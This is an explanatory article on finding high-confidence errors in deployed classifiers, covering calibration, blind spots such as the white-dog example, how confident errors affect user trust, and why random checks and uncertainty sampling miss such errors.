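# Finding and correcting high-confidence errors in deployed classifiers with human help

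## What is a high-confidence error, and how does it differ from an error near the decision boundary?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. It might label a photograph "cat" or "dog", a web page "hate speech" or "harmless", or a chest X-ray "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Developers usually collect examples labelled with the right class (the training data) and run a learning procedure that adjusts the program until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible, rather than writing the sorting rules themselves. They then deploy the classifier on inputs that nobody has labelled, and it misclassifies some of them.

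Most classifiers return a confidence score with each answer, usually a number between 0 and 1, that should indicate how likely the answer is to be right. Organisations use the score to decide which answers their staff will check. Aroyo and Paritosh (2021), in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*, illustrate the usual arrangement with a photograph that may or may not show a cat. A person checks the photograph only when the classifier is uncertain. Staff can therefore correct wrong answers with low scores, but the organisation may never learn of wrong answers with high scores.

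### Scores and the decision boundary

A classifier works on features, the measurable properties of an input, such as the colour of an animal's fur or the number of times a certain word occurs on a page. In logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, each feature carries a weight. The program multiplies every feature by its weight, adds the results into a single number z, and turns z into a probability for one of the two classes, here "cat":

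p = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

At z = 0 the formula gives p = 0.5, so the two classes are equally likely. At z = 3 it gives about 0.953, and at z = −3 about 0.047, which means the probability of "dog" is about 0.953. The confidence score is the larger of p and 1 − p, so with two classes it never falls below 0.5.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs for which z is exactly 0. The classifier outputs "cat" on one side and "dog" on the other, and the confidence score rises as z moves away from 0 in either direction. Neural networks use a much longer calculation, and with many classes they return a probability for each, but the confidence score is still the probability of the most probable class.

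Suppose a picture of a dog yields z = 0.1. The classifier answers "cat" with a score of 0.525. This is a boundary error, and the score was close enough to 0.5 to indicate that the answer could easily be wrong. If another picture of a dog yields z = 3, the classifier again answers "cat", but with a score of 0.953. This is a high-confidence error, a wrong prediction whose score is above a stated threshold.

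Much of the older literature calls an error near the decision boundary a "known unknown" and a high-confidence error an "unknown unknown", phrases that Donald Rumsfeld made famous in 2002. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost applied these terms to classifiers in their 2011 paper *Beat the Machine*, using the example of a firm that screens web pages for hate speech so that advertisers' brands don't appear beside it. They also called the two kinds of error "near misses" and "big misses", and pointed out that the standard way of choosing cases for people to label finds near misses but overlooks big misses, because it picks the cases where the classifier is least certain.

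Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, turned the idea into a formal search problem that later work has built on. They treat the classifier as a black box that returns a class and a score, and single out a "critical class", for which false alarms are harmful. The search covers only inputs that the classifier has assigned to the critical class with a score above the threshold. An oracle, a person or process that can supply the true class at a cost, determines which of these are errors.

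The older name can mislead, because an error counts as "unknown" when the classifier's score gives no sign of it, even if people already know about it. A developer may have already found a whole family of such errors, but until someone changes the classifier, the next input of that family will get the same wrong answer with the same high score.

### The white dog

In the best-known illustration, from Lakkaraju and colleagues, the training data contain black dogs, and white and brown cats. The features include nose shape, whiskers, colour, and eye shape, several of which could distinguish cats from dogs. But colour alone separates the two classes perfectly in these pictures, so a classifier that uses only colour makes no mistakes in training. It then labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence.

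Suppose a classifier uses only two features, colour and nose shape. Colour counts as +1 if the animal is not black and −1 if it is black. Nose shape counts as +1 if it is cat-like and −1 if it is dog-like. Every training cat then scores +1 on both features, and every training dog scores −1 on both. Any two weights that add up to 3 give z = 3 for each cat and z = −3 for each dog.

| Weight on colour | Weight on nose shape | Result on the training pictures | Result on a white dog |
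|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | all correct, at 0.953 | "cat" at 0.953 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | all correct, at 0.953 | 0.5, on the boundary |
| 0 | 3 | all correct, at 0.953 | "dog" at 0.953 |

The three classifiers perform identically on the training data, and testing them on more pictures of the same sort would not tell them apart. They differ only on animals that are missing from the training data. The classifier that training produces depends on the details of the learning procedure and on how cleanly it can measure each feature. Colour is easy to measure in photographs and nose shape is not, which favours the first row. Colour is a shortcut feature here, a property that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably in use. With the weights in the first row, the classifier labels every white dog "cat" and every black cat "dog", all with a confidence of 0.953.

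Lakkaraju and colleagues also ran an experiment close to their illustration, using 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs. They split the photographs in half and kept only black dogs and non-black cats in the training half. The test pictures that the classifier labeled "cat" included groups of white chihuahuas, brown dogs and white cats. Their search procedure kept choosing pictures from the two groups of dogs, where the errors were, and soon chose few of the white cats, which resembled the training data. A region of similar inputs where high-confidence errors are concentrated, as they were in these groups of dogs, is called a blind spot.

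### Calibration

Judging whether a score of 0.95 is trustworthy requires looking at many predictions. A classifier is calibrated if, among all its predictions with confidence p, a fraction p are right. Of 1,000 predictions made at 0.95, a calibrated classifier gets about 50 wrong. If the errors are independent, 19 in 20 such batches will contain between roughly 37 and 63 errors. These are high-confidence errors by any ordinary threshold, but they don't indicate a defect in the score.

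The usual measure of departure from this ideal is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Suppose a classifier makes 600 predictions at 0.95 confidence and gets 570 right, a gap of zero, and makes 400 at 0.80 and gets 280 right, a gap of 0.10. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04. If it had got 360 of the 400 right, the ECE would also be 0.04, because the measure doesn't distinguish overconfidence (more errors than the scores imply) from underconfidence. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out.

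Calibration differs from accuracy, and a calibrated score need not be useful. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, which makes it perfectly calibrated. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that such constant scores give right and wrong answers the same number, so no threshold could pick out the answers to check.

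### Expected, excess and clustered errors

Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, concluded that if confident predictions are wrong exactly as often as their scores imply, finding many high-confidence errors confirms only that the classifier performs as expected. They proposed looking instead for more errors than the scores imply, and measuring the excess with a ratio borrowed from medical statistics. The ratio is the number of errors found divided by the number expected, which is the sum of 1 − c over all the predictions checked, where c is the confidence score. A ratio of 1 means that the scores were accurate, and a ratio of 3 means that there were three times as many errors as they implied.

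Even a ratio of 1 can hide a blind spot. Imagine 1,000 pictures that a classifier has labelled "cat", each at 0.95, with 40 white dogs among them:

| Pictures labelled "cat" at 0.95 | Number | Errors expected | Errors found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White dogs | 40 | 2 | 40 | 20 |
| All others | 960 | 48 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Together | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 1.0 |

The scores are calibrated overall because the classifier's accuracy on everything except white dogs is somewhat above 0.95, which offsets its errors on every white dog. A clustered error is thus an excess error within a slice, a describable subset of the data such as "white dogs", regardless of whether the scores are calibrated overall.

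When errors are as frequent as the score predicts and follow no pattern, the score itself needs no correction. An organisation can allow for these errors, for instance by having staff check a share of the confident cases too, or it can try to reduce them by giving the classifier better information. How much better information helps depends on the type of uncertainty. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, restating earlier work, distinguish uncertainty in the input itself, which no amount of data removes, from uncertainty due to what the model has not learned, which shrinks with more data.

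When a classifier is overconfident overall, its scores need to be recalibrated. Temperature scaling and similar methods rescale the scores after training, so a prediction that scored 0.95 might score 0.85. The predicted labels don't change, but more of the doubtful predictions fall into the range that people review.

Neither fixes a blind spot. In the table above, any rule that lowers a score of 0.95 lowers it for both the white dogs and the real cats. The repair has to change the classifier's labels, data or features, and it is worthwhile because one change can remove a whole family of errors. The available features must be able to distinguish the affected inputs, which Lakkaraju and colleagues state as an assumption of their method. If nothing in the recorded data separates white dogs from white cats, no algorithm can learn to search for the dogs, and retraining on the same features will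 not help.

Lakkaraju and colleagues measured how much confident errors cluster in four datasets. They divided the confident predictions into groups with similar features and scores, then used entropy to measure how evenly the errors were spread over the groups. Entropy was 32 to 37% lower than in random groups of the same sizes, so the errors were more concentrated in some groups than in others. But in three of the datasets the researchers had removed whole subgroups from the training half, and in the fourth they trained on reviews of electronics and tested on reviews of books. The result therefore supports the claim that systematic gaps in training data produce clusters, but it doesn't show what share of the confident errors in an ordinary deployed classifier come from such gaps.

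### Where does high confidence begin?

Any count of high-confidence errors depends on a confidence threshold, which can't be derived mathematically. Lakkaraju and colleagues let the system's designer choose it and use 0.65 in their own experiments. *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* (Bansal and Weld, 2018) keeps it as a free parameter in its definition. Maurer and Bennette call the threshold "arbitrary" and report that 0.65 is typical for two-class problems.

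A threshold of 0.65 is low. That score corresponds to z = 0.62, not far from the boundary, and a calibrated classifier is wrong in 35 of every 100 predictions it makes with that score. Few people would call such a prediction confident. The number of high-confidence errors also depends heavily on the threshold. If a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 1,000 predictions at each of the scores 0.70, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, it will make about 300, 200, 100, 50 and 10 errors respectively. About 660 of these are high-confidence errors if the threshold is 0.65, 160 if it is 0.85, and 10 if it is 0.97. Two studies' counts of "unknown unknowns" are therefore comparable only if both used the same threshold.

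A confidence threshold of 0.65 also captures different kinds of errors in different datasets. Maurer and Bennette plotted overconfidence against the confidence score for classifiers on four standard test sets. Overconfidence was worst just above 0.65 for two sets of sentences about films, but at much higher scores for Amazon reviews and for cat and dog photographs. A list of errors above 0.65 from the film sentences would therefore consist largely of cases that a slightly stricter threshold would have sent to a human reviewer anyway.

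Grading errors by the classifier's confidence removes the need for a threshold and keeps information that a threshold discards. Attenberg and colleagues paid people to find pages that the hate-speech classifier got wrong, and the payment rose with the classifier's confidence, up to 50 cents for errors made at close to 100%. A threshold is still convenient when an organisation has set a score above which nobody reviews the classifier's decisions, and that score is then the natural threshold to use.

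### Do the two kinds of error have different causes?

Errors near the decision boundary are commonly attributed to noise (blurred pictures, ambiguous sentences and cases on which experts would disagree), and high-confidence errors to faulty training data. Bansal and Weld draw a similar distinction as a map, with low-confidence mistakes in strips along the decision boundary and blind spots as islands well inside one class. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) gives some support to the explanation of boundary errors. It argues that when language models (the programs behind chatbots) classify texts, their uncertainty comes much more from ambiguity in the task than from missing knowledge.

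This account has several exceptions, though. Noise also produces confident errors. If 95 of every 100 patients with the same test results have a disease, the best possible classifier will predict the disease with 0.95 confidence for all 100 and be wrong for five of them, even if its training data is flawless.

Wrong labels also produce high-confidence errors, in two ways. If a tester has labelled a cat as a dog, the classifier's correct and confident "cat" is recorded as a high-confidence error. And if the people who labelled the training data consistently misjudged one sort of case, the classifier will learn to repeat their mistake with high confidence. Attenberg and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that nobody would dispute the true class once it was known. That is a strong assumption for hate speech, and they note that good labels often require more than one person's judgement per page.

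Faulty training data can produce errors on the decision boundary. In the second row of the white-dog table, the training data have the same gap as in the first, but the classifier scores the white dog at 0.5.

An input can have a confident score and still lie close to the decision boundary in feature space, so "near the boundary" is safe only as a statement about the score. In logistic regression, an input's distance from the boundary equals |z| divided by the length of the weight vector (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). An input with z = 3 always scores 0.953, but it lies 3 units from the boundary if the weight vector has length 1 and 0.03 units away if it has length 100. A deep neural network, which passes its input through many layers of calculation, has no single set of weights to divide by, and its score can rise gently in one place and steeply in another. Where it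 rises steeply, a confident prediction can lie very close to the boundary. The extreme case is the adversarial image, which a program has deliberately altered so that the classifier gets it wrong. Aroyo and Paritosh liken such images to optical illusions for computers. If a slight alteration turns one confident answer into another, the boundary must run somewhere in the small gap between the two pictures.

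An error's confidence score tends to reflect its cause, which helps in deciding where to look first, but the score alone does not show whether a particular confident error came from noise, a bad label or a gap in the data. Whatever the cause, high-confidence errors differ in practice from errors near the decision boundary because only a low score prompts someone to check the prediction.

### How well calibrated are current classifiers?

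Since about 2017, the standard view has been that neural networks for image classification are overconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three recent designs with three established ones on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and found that the recent ones were underconfident. Their confidence scores were lower than their accuracy, and their expected calibration error (ECE) was larger than that of the older networks. ConvNeXt, one of the recent designs, classified 86.2% of the pictures correctly and had an ECE of 0.094, while the older Vision Transformer classified 81.8% correctly and had an ECE of 0.038. On a new set of photographs collected in the same way, the ECE of the newer networks fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older ones rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Unfamiliar data raise confidence relative to accuracy,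 which offset part of the newer networks' underconfidence.

The good results on ImageNet did not generalise well. When Hekler and colleagues adapted four of the designs to medical images (breast ultrasound, skin lesions, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays), the ranking changed, and the convolutional networks, old and new, were better calibrated than the transformers. When they artificially corrupted the skin images, calibration error again grew along with classification error. They attribute the good calibration on ImageNet to extensive earlier training on many similar images. Most organisations that deploy a classifier have small, imbalanced datasets with few classes, which are much closer to the medical case. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a broad survey, still describes significant miscalibration in modern networks, usually towards overconfidence.

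Language models now do a good deal of classification, often with no training examples for the task. One can measure a model's confidence by reading off the probability it assigns to the words of its answer or by asking it to state a number, and the two can disagree. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports from a preregistered study that the models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. The excess was larger on hard tasks, and on the easiest ones the models were underconfident. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a confidence threshold to catch errors, because confidence overstates accuracy most on the tasks where errors are most frequent.

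Calibration results on classification tasks vary widely. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) compared the confidence that 19 language models stated when labelling texts for social research. Claude Opus 5 had a median expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.066 across tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 had 0.073 and Claude Sonnet 5 had 0.075; the other 16 were all above 0.157. The interval for Opus 5 runs from 0.046 to 0.137, so the order of the top three means little, but they are well ahead of most of the other models. On a narrower task, classifying passages from meetings of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, *Op-Fed* (2025) measured ECEs of 0.20 and 0.14 for GPT-5 on two questions, 0.13 and 0.06 for the smaller GPT-5 nano, and 0.09 and 0.17 for Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 was worse calibrated than GPT-5 nano on both questions, and no model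 was best on both.

If a classifier is overconfident by 0.20 at a score of 0.95, then 250 of every 1,000 predictions at that score are wrong, although the score implies only 50. An ECE of 0.20 does not show that this is happening, because ECE averages over all scores and includes both overconfidence and underconfidence.

*Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models as content moderators and measured calibration separately on harmful and benign items. Llama-3.1-8B had an overall ECE of 0.368, computed from word probabilities. Its ECE was 0.030, close to perfect, on harmful items and 0.730 on benign items, which it tended to flag by mistake. Part of this gap comes from sorting items by their true class, which the classifier did not know. Even a calibrated classifier will look worse on one side of such a split. This effect does not so easily explain why OLMo-2-7B, which had the lowest overall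 ECE in the ranking at 0.127, also missed more harmful items than any other model.

Developers publish little on the subject. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no measurement of calibration. They present the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. For now, an organisation that wants to know how many of a model's confident answers are wrong on its own material has to sample those answers and pay someone to check them.

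## Do confident mistakes damage trust more than uncertain ones?

Confident mistakes may damage trust more than uncertain ones, but few experiments compare the two directly. There is more evidence that people tend to rely less on a system after discovering that it was confidently wrong, and that when they don't notice an error, they are more likely to accept the wrong answer if its stated confidence is high. This evidence comes from experiments conducted mostly with lay people doing short tasks.

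### Trust, reliance and warranted trust

Trust can mean an attitude, which researchers measure by asking people about it. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked participants to rate their trust in a model from 1 to 10. They also measured reliance, which is behaviour, by counting how often participants whose first answer differed from the model's switched to the model's answer after seeing it.

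Neither measure shows whether trust is warranted, meaning that it matches how reliable the model is on the case at hand. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, distinguish calibrating trust from enhancing it. Telling people that a model is highly accurate can make them accept its predictions more often without helping them tell which are right.

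*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure called appropriate reliance. It counts the cases in which a person ends up right despite wrong advice, or gives up a wrong answer for correct advice. If the person and the system were both right throughout, the case counts only if the person became more confident, and if both were wrong throughout, only if the person became less confident.

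People's opinions of a classifier can differ from how they act on its errors. Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, asked 130 crowd workers to correct a classifier trained to recognise cats and dogs. A yellow border marked every error as low-confidence. One group saw errors only on cats and dogs, and the other saw errors only on squirrels and other small mammals that the classifier had never learned to label. The second group said they understood better how the model worked, but they corrected fewer of its errors. The groups did not differ in their stated willingness to rely on it. The difference in understanding was modest (p = 0.039) and appeared on only one of four rating scales.

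### Why might a high-confidence error do more harm?

Negativity bias, the tendency to give more weight to bad events than to good ones, is one possible reason that confident mistakes would damage trust more than uncertain ones. Yin and colleagues cite earlier research on a simulated factory line, in which an automated quality monitor's failures affected users' trust more than its successes did. But both kinds of mistake are failures, so the bias explains a difference between them only if a confident mistake is a worse event, either because it violates a stronger expectation or because it does more harm.

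A second argument is that confident errors do more damage before anyone notices them, because users take fewer precautions when the score is high. If a classifier wrongly reports "no pneumonia" with a score of 0.55, a doctor will probably look at the X-ray again, but at 0.98 the doctor may send the patient home.

Part of the asymmetry would arise even without any psychological bias. Suppose a user has seen N answers at a certain confidence score, and a fraction p of them were right. If the user estimates accuracy by simple counting, one more error lowers the estimate by p/(N + 1), and one more right answer raises it by (1 − p)/(N + 1). For N = 20 and a classifier whose accuracy has so far matched its scores:

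| Confidence score | Fall after one error | Rise after one right answer | Right answers needed to offset one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.026 | 0.021 | 1.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.002 | 19 |

Someone who only counts a classifier's right and wrong answers will lose more trust after a confident error and take far longer to regain it. So an experiment in which failures change trust more than successes do doesn't by itself show that people overreact.

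### What happens after people see confident errors?

The most detailed evidence comes from a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023). The 297 players, recruited online, each saw 60 invented questions whose answers nobody could know, along with a simulated system's answer and confidence score for each. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then found out if they were correct. In ordinary rounds, the system was right 70% of the time, and its confidence scores ranged from 45% to 85% when it was right and from 20% to 55% when it was wrong.

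A control group of 39 players saw only ordinary rounds. Another 30 players saw ten ordinary rounds, then five wrong answers with confidence scores between 70% and 100%, then 45 more ordinary rounds. The control group bet an average of 7 cents and judged 89% of answers correctly, while the group that saw the confident errors bet an average of 5 cents and judged 78% correctly. Comparing players' bets before and after the errors gives a drop of 1.4 cents.

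A further 40 players saw five right answers with scores between 10% and 40% instead of the confident errors. Their bets fell by less, but their later earnings were almost as low, at 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 for the players who saw confident errors and 5.2 for the control group.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors shown | Change in bet (cents) | Average bet after question 40 (cents) | Correct judgements after question 40 |
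|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.8 | 92% |
| 1 | −0.5 (not significant) | 6.4 | 88% |
| 3 | −0.8 | 5.9 | 82% |
| 5 | −1.4 | 5.3 | 90% |
| 7 | −1.2 | 5.5 | 86% |
| 9 | −0.9 | 5.8 | 84% |

The drop in bets stopped growing after five errors. Each group had only 27 to 39 people, so small differences between them may be noise. Late in the session, players who had seen five confident errors could again judge whether the system was right almost as well as the control group, but they still bet 1.5 cents less.

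The game doesn't show whether confident errors do more harm than uncertain ones, because the group with confident errors also saw more errors overall, and no group saw five extra low-confidence errors for comparison. The control group saw about 18 low-confidence errors per player, and its bets still rose early in the session, which suggests that such errors did little harm. But players could profit from a low-confidence error by betting that the answer was wrong.

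The ordinary rounds were also unusually predictable. By design, every answer with a score above 55% was right and every answer below 45% was wrong, so the confident errors were the first exceptions to this rule. Users of a calibrated classifier would see occasional errors at a score of 95% from the start, and another one might surprise them less.

Capiola, Harris and colleagues (2025), a group at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, tested this question more closely in *Are you sure about that?*. Each participant worked with several image classifiers that differed in accuracy and confidence. In most cases, participants trusted the confident but inaccurate models less, performed worse with them and took longer to decide. Harris and colleagues report that in earlier studies by members of the same group, novices rated such models the least trustworthy of all combinations of confidence and performance.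 Those combinations included inaccurate models with low confidence, so these studies suggest that high confidence adds to the damage. However, the 2025 result comes from post hoc analyses. Because it concerns models that were often wrong, it also doesn't show what one confident error does to trust in a model that is usually right.

Two influential sets of experiments show that people react to errors in general, but neither varied the confidence of individual predictions. Yin and colleagues asked 1,994 crowd workers to predict whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. Before the workers saw how well the model did, its stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often they switched to its answer. After they learned that it had got 80% of the first 20 cases right, that share fell to 1.4%.

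In a second experiment with 757 people, some saw a model that was right only 55% of the time, and claiming 90% accuracy rather than 60% made no detectable difference for them. In a third experiment, with 1,042 people and claims of 50% and 90%, the claim mattered at every level of observed accuracy, and observed accuracy changed reliance under both claims. But participants saw only a total score halfway through, not which predictions were wrong, so they couldn't react to a particular confident error.

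*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports that people chose a statistical model's forecasts less often after seeing its results, including its mistakes. In five studies, two with crowd workers and three in a university laboratory, with 206 to 1,036 people in each, participants forecast the success of business students or ranked US states by airline passengers. They chose whether a person's forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus. People who had seen both sets of forecasts and their results were among the least likely to choose the model, although 83% of them had seen it do better. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's.

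These results show that people abandon a model after fairly small mistakes but tolerate larger ones from a person. Seeing the human forecasts significantly reduced confidence in the human in only one of the four studies that tested for it. The model's forecasts came without confidence scores, so the results don't show that people punish confident errors in particular.

### When do people accept an error because it is confident?

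Showing people a model's confidence score changes how often they follow its advice, before they know whether the advice is right. Zhang and colleagues asked 72 crowd workers to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from a model whose confidence scores were well calibrated. Without the scores, workers switched to the model's answer about equally often at all confidence levels. With the scores, they switched much more often when confidence was above 80%. This happened even when they had to choose whether to use the model's answer without seeing it.

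The scores thus led workers to rely more on the predictions that were more likely to be right, but the final decisions were no more accurate. Workers alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. The cases with low scores were also hard for people, so knowing that the model was unsure didn't help workers who had no better answer.

Users who have learned to rely on high scores will also accept the errors in a blind spot. They will accept the label "cat" for the white dogs as readily as for the real cats.

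Fregosi and colleagues tested this danger more directly. They gave 184 adults 20 logic puzzles to solve, first alone and then with advice from a simulated system. The advice was right for half the puzzles and came with a label of high, medium or low confidence. When right answers were labeled high confidence and wrong ones low, participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points. When the labels were reversed, it rose by 2 points.

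They also calculated an index of automation bias, which rises as more people give up a right answer to follow wrong advice. Confident errors misled people more, with an index of 0.46 (95% interval 0.34 to 0.62) for wrong advice given with high confidence and 0.14 (0.09 to 0.21) for wrong advice given with low confidence. However, every participant received the same advice on the same puzzle, so differences between puzzles may explain part of the gap. The index also didn't rise steadily with confidence, as it was lowest, at 0.07, for medium confidence.

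People also tended to reject correct advice more when confidence was low. An index of this tendency, called conservatism bias, was 5.96 when confidence was low and 0.53 when it was high. Simply lowering a classifier's scores to prevent over-reliance could therefore make people reject correct answers.

Participants' ratings of the advice were a poor guide to its quality. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated high-confidence advice 2.48 for usefulness and low-confidence advice 1.87. The ratings for advice with well-matched and reversed labels were much closer, at 2.21 and 2.09. Users could therefore give a classifier good ratings in a survey even if its confidence was often misplaced.

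Both dangers can exist because each depends on what users find out. Dhuliawala and colleagues told players the truth after every bet, but the procedure Fregosi and colleagues describe has no such step. Deployed classifiers often resemble the second case, because people don't check a prediction when its score is high. They may go on accepting the errors until an outside event reveals them, and only then lose trust.

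However, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou concluded in 2022 that uncalibrated models can improve how well people and AI perform together. This is plausible where people ignore too much good advice, since a higher confidence score may persuade them to take it. Dhuliawala and colleagues reply that this work didn't study how miscalibration affects people over time. Fregosi and colleagues object that exaggerated scores raise concerns about transparency and over-reliance, especially in critical settings where people remain accountable for the decision.

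### When is a loss of trust the right response?

After several confident errors, a user should trust the scores less. By the counting rule above, offsetting five errors at 0.95 takes 95 right answers at that score. The players in the betting game saw only 45 more rounds, about 31 of them with right answers, and they weren't told that the system had returned to normal. Their lower bets cost them money, but that doesn't make the bets unreasonable given what they knew. If the system's operator had shown them that it had found and removed the fault, they would have had good reason to regain trust faster.

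Whether to stop using a system also depends on the alternative. In the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. It was reasonable for participants to lower their opinion of the model after seeing it err, but choosing the worse forecaster was still a mistake. After seeing the model's results, they were about equally confident in the model and the human, yet most bet on the human.

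Users should also lose trust only in the kinds of cases where the errors occur. In the earlier example of 1,000 pictures labelled "cat", a user who learns that some are white dogs should stop accepting the label for white animals that might be dogs, but should trust it more than before on the rest, where it is right 99% of the time.

People seem to make this adjustment only partly. Dhuliawala and colleagues gave some players a mixture of trivia and mathematics questions, with confident errors in only one of the two subjects. Bets fell by 0.94 cents in the affected subject and by 0.53 cents in the other, so players distinguished between the subjects, but more than half of the effect carried over. The game made this distinction easy by labelling each question's subject. But users of a deployed classifier must first work out what its errors have in common, and an update to the model can make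 that knowledge obsolete.

### Do explanations or experts restore warranted trust?

Explaining a prediction might help people spot a confident error, but the evidence for this is weak. Zhang and colleagues showed nine crowd workers a chart of how much each fact about a person had contributed to the model's income prediction. Like people given no extra information, these workers switched to the model's answer about as often when its confidence was high as when it was low. Nine people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

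Zhang and colleagues also re-examined a study by Lai and Tan in which explanations had increased both trust and accuracy. The explanations made people more willing to accept the model's answers, right or wrong. Accuracy rose because the model was right 87% of the time and people alone only 51%, so almost anything that made people follow the model more would have improved their results. With a less accurate model, or inside a blind spot, the same increase in trust would do harm.

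*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar mismatch. Participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, although their confidence had risen during the task. The researchers had told them that the AI's past accuracy was about 76%. The reported test statistics imply only about 27 participants, so this too is a small study.

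Explanations might still expose some confident errors. If an explanation shows that a classifier labelled an animal "cat" because of its white fur, someone who knows that dogs can be white has a reason to reject the answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people can improve on a model when they know things it doesn't. They tried to create this situation by withholding marital status from the model and telling some workers so, but this made no significant difference to how much the workers relied on the model. The workers were not experts, and one extra fact may not have given them enough of an advantage.

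Most of the evidence on trust, including the findings on stated accuracy, displayed scores and the lasting effect of confident errors, comes from people recruited online for small payments. In the betting game, "lasting" means until the end of a session of about seven minutes. Dhuliawala and colleagues note that longer gaps between uses might weaken the effect, and that a missed tumour does far more harm than a lost bet. A radiologist who works with the same classifier for months could react more strongly to a confident error or learn to work around it.

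People who know a subject well can still be wrong to distrust an algorithm. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people with more knowledge of the subject relied less on an algorithm's forecasts and did worse as a result. Yin and colleagues describe a later study by Dietvorst's group in which people relied on an algorithm more when they could make small adjustments to its forecasts. Relying on it more is an improvement only if the adjusted forecasts are good enough to justify it.

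Experts who help repair a model, as Dutch truck inspectors did with a government risk model, may come to trust it because it has improved or because they worked on it. Distinguishing these reasons would require checking whether the experts follow its right predictions and reject its wrong ones more often than before.

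## How well do people find confident errors by trying to beat the classifier?

People who try to make a classifier fail can find confident errors that routine checks almost always miss. In the best-known experiment, 27% of the web pages that players submitted exposed an error in a hate-speech classifier, compared with 9% of the pages in an ordinary quality check. These percentages measure how productive the search was, not how often the classifier fails in use or how many kinds of error the players missed.

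### Why do ordinary checks miss confident errors?

People report some classifier errors without being asked. For example, a customer who finds a fraudulent charge on her credit card will tell the bank. But if a hate-speech classifier labels a hateful page as benign, the firm that runs it will usually never find out unless someone looks for such errors.

The simplest check is to draw a random sample of pages and have people label them. Attenberg and colleagues worked out what this costs if 0.1% of pages contain hate speech and the classifier is right about 95% of the pages in each class. (Their paper prints "95% error rate" here, but the sums work only if 95% is the accuracy.) A typical sample of 20,000 pages would divide like this:

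| True class | Labelled "hate speech" | Labelled "benign" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Benign | 999 | 18,981 | 19,980 |

The most harmful error is a hate-speech page labelled benign, because an advertisement may appear beside it. Inspectors would have to look at about 20,000 pages on average to find one, and they would also find about 1,000 false alarms. Skipping the pages that the classifier flagged hardly helps, since 18,982 would remain. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one missed page, inspectors would have to look at about 60,000.

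*Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk* (Ipeirotis, 2011), a talk on the same project, gives typical labelling costs. A student intern could label 200 websites an hour for $15, and workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, could label 2,500 an hour for $12. At those rates, 20,000 pages would cost $1,500 with interns, or $96 with crowd workers who each judge a page once. But one judgement per page is not enough for such a rare class. If inspectors mislabel only 1% of pages, the one real find will be hard to pick out among about 200 mistakes.

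Careless inspectors can also look accurate when the pages they are looking for are rare. In an example from Ipeirotis, 85% of websites are suitable for everyone and 15% are pornographic. A worker who labels every site as suitable is wrong 15% of the time, while an honest worker who gets 80% of each class right is wrong 20% of the time. If 0.1% of pages contained hate speech, someone who called every page benign would be right 99.9% of the time without finding any hate speech.

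Active learning tries to make better use of people's time by having an algorithm choose which examples they label next. Its usual rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the least certain predictions first, which steers people away from confident errors. If white dogs all score 0.953 as cats, people will see every picture that scores 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8 before they see a white dog, and the labeling budget will probably run out before then. Sampling confident predictions at random avoids this bias but is slow. Attenberg and colleagues estimate that with a capable classifier in production, people may have to check millions of confident positive predictions to find one error.

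### From searching for examples to beating the machine

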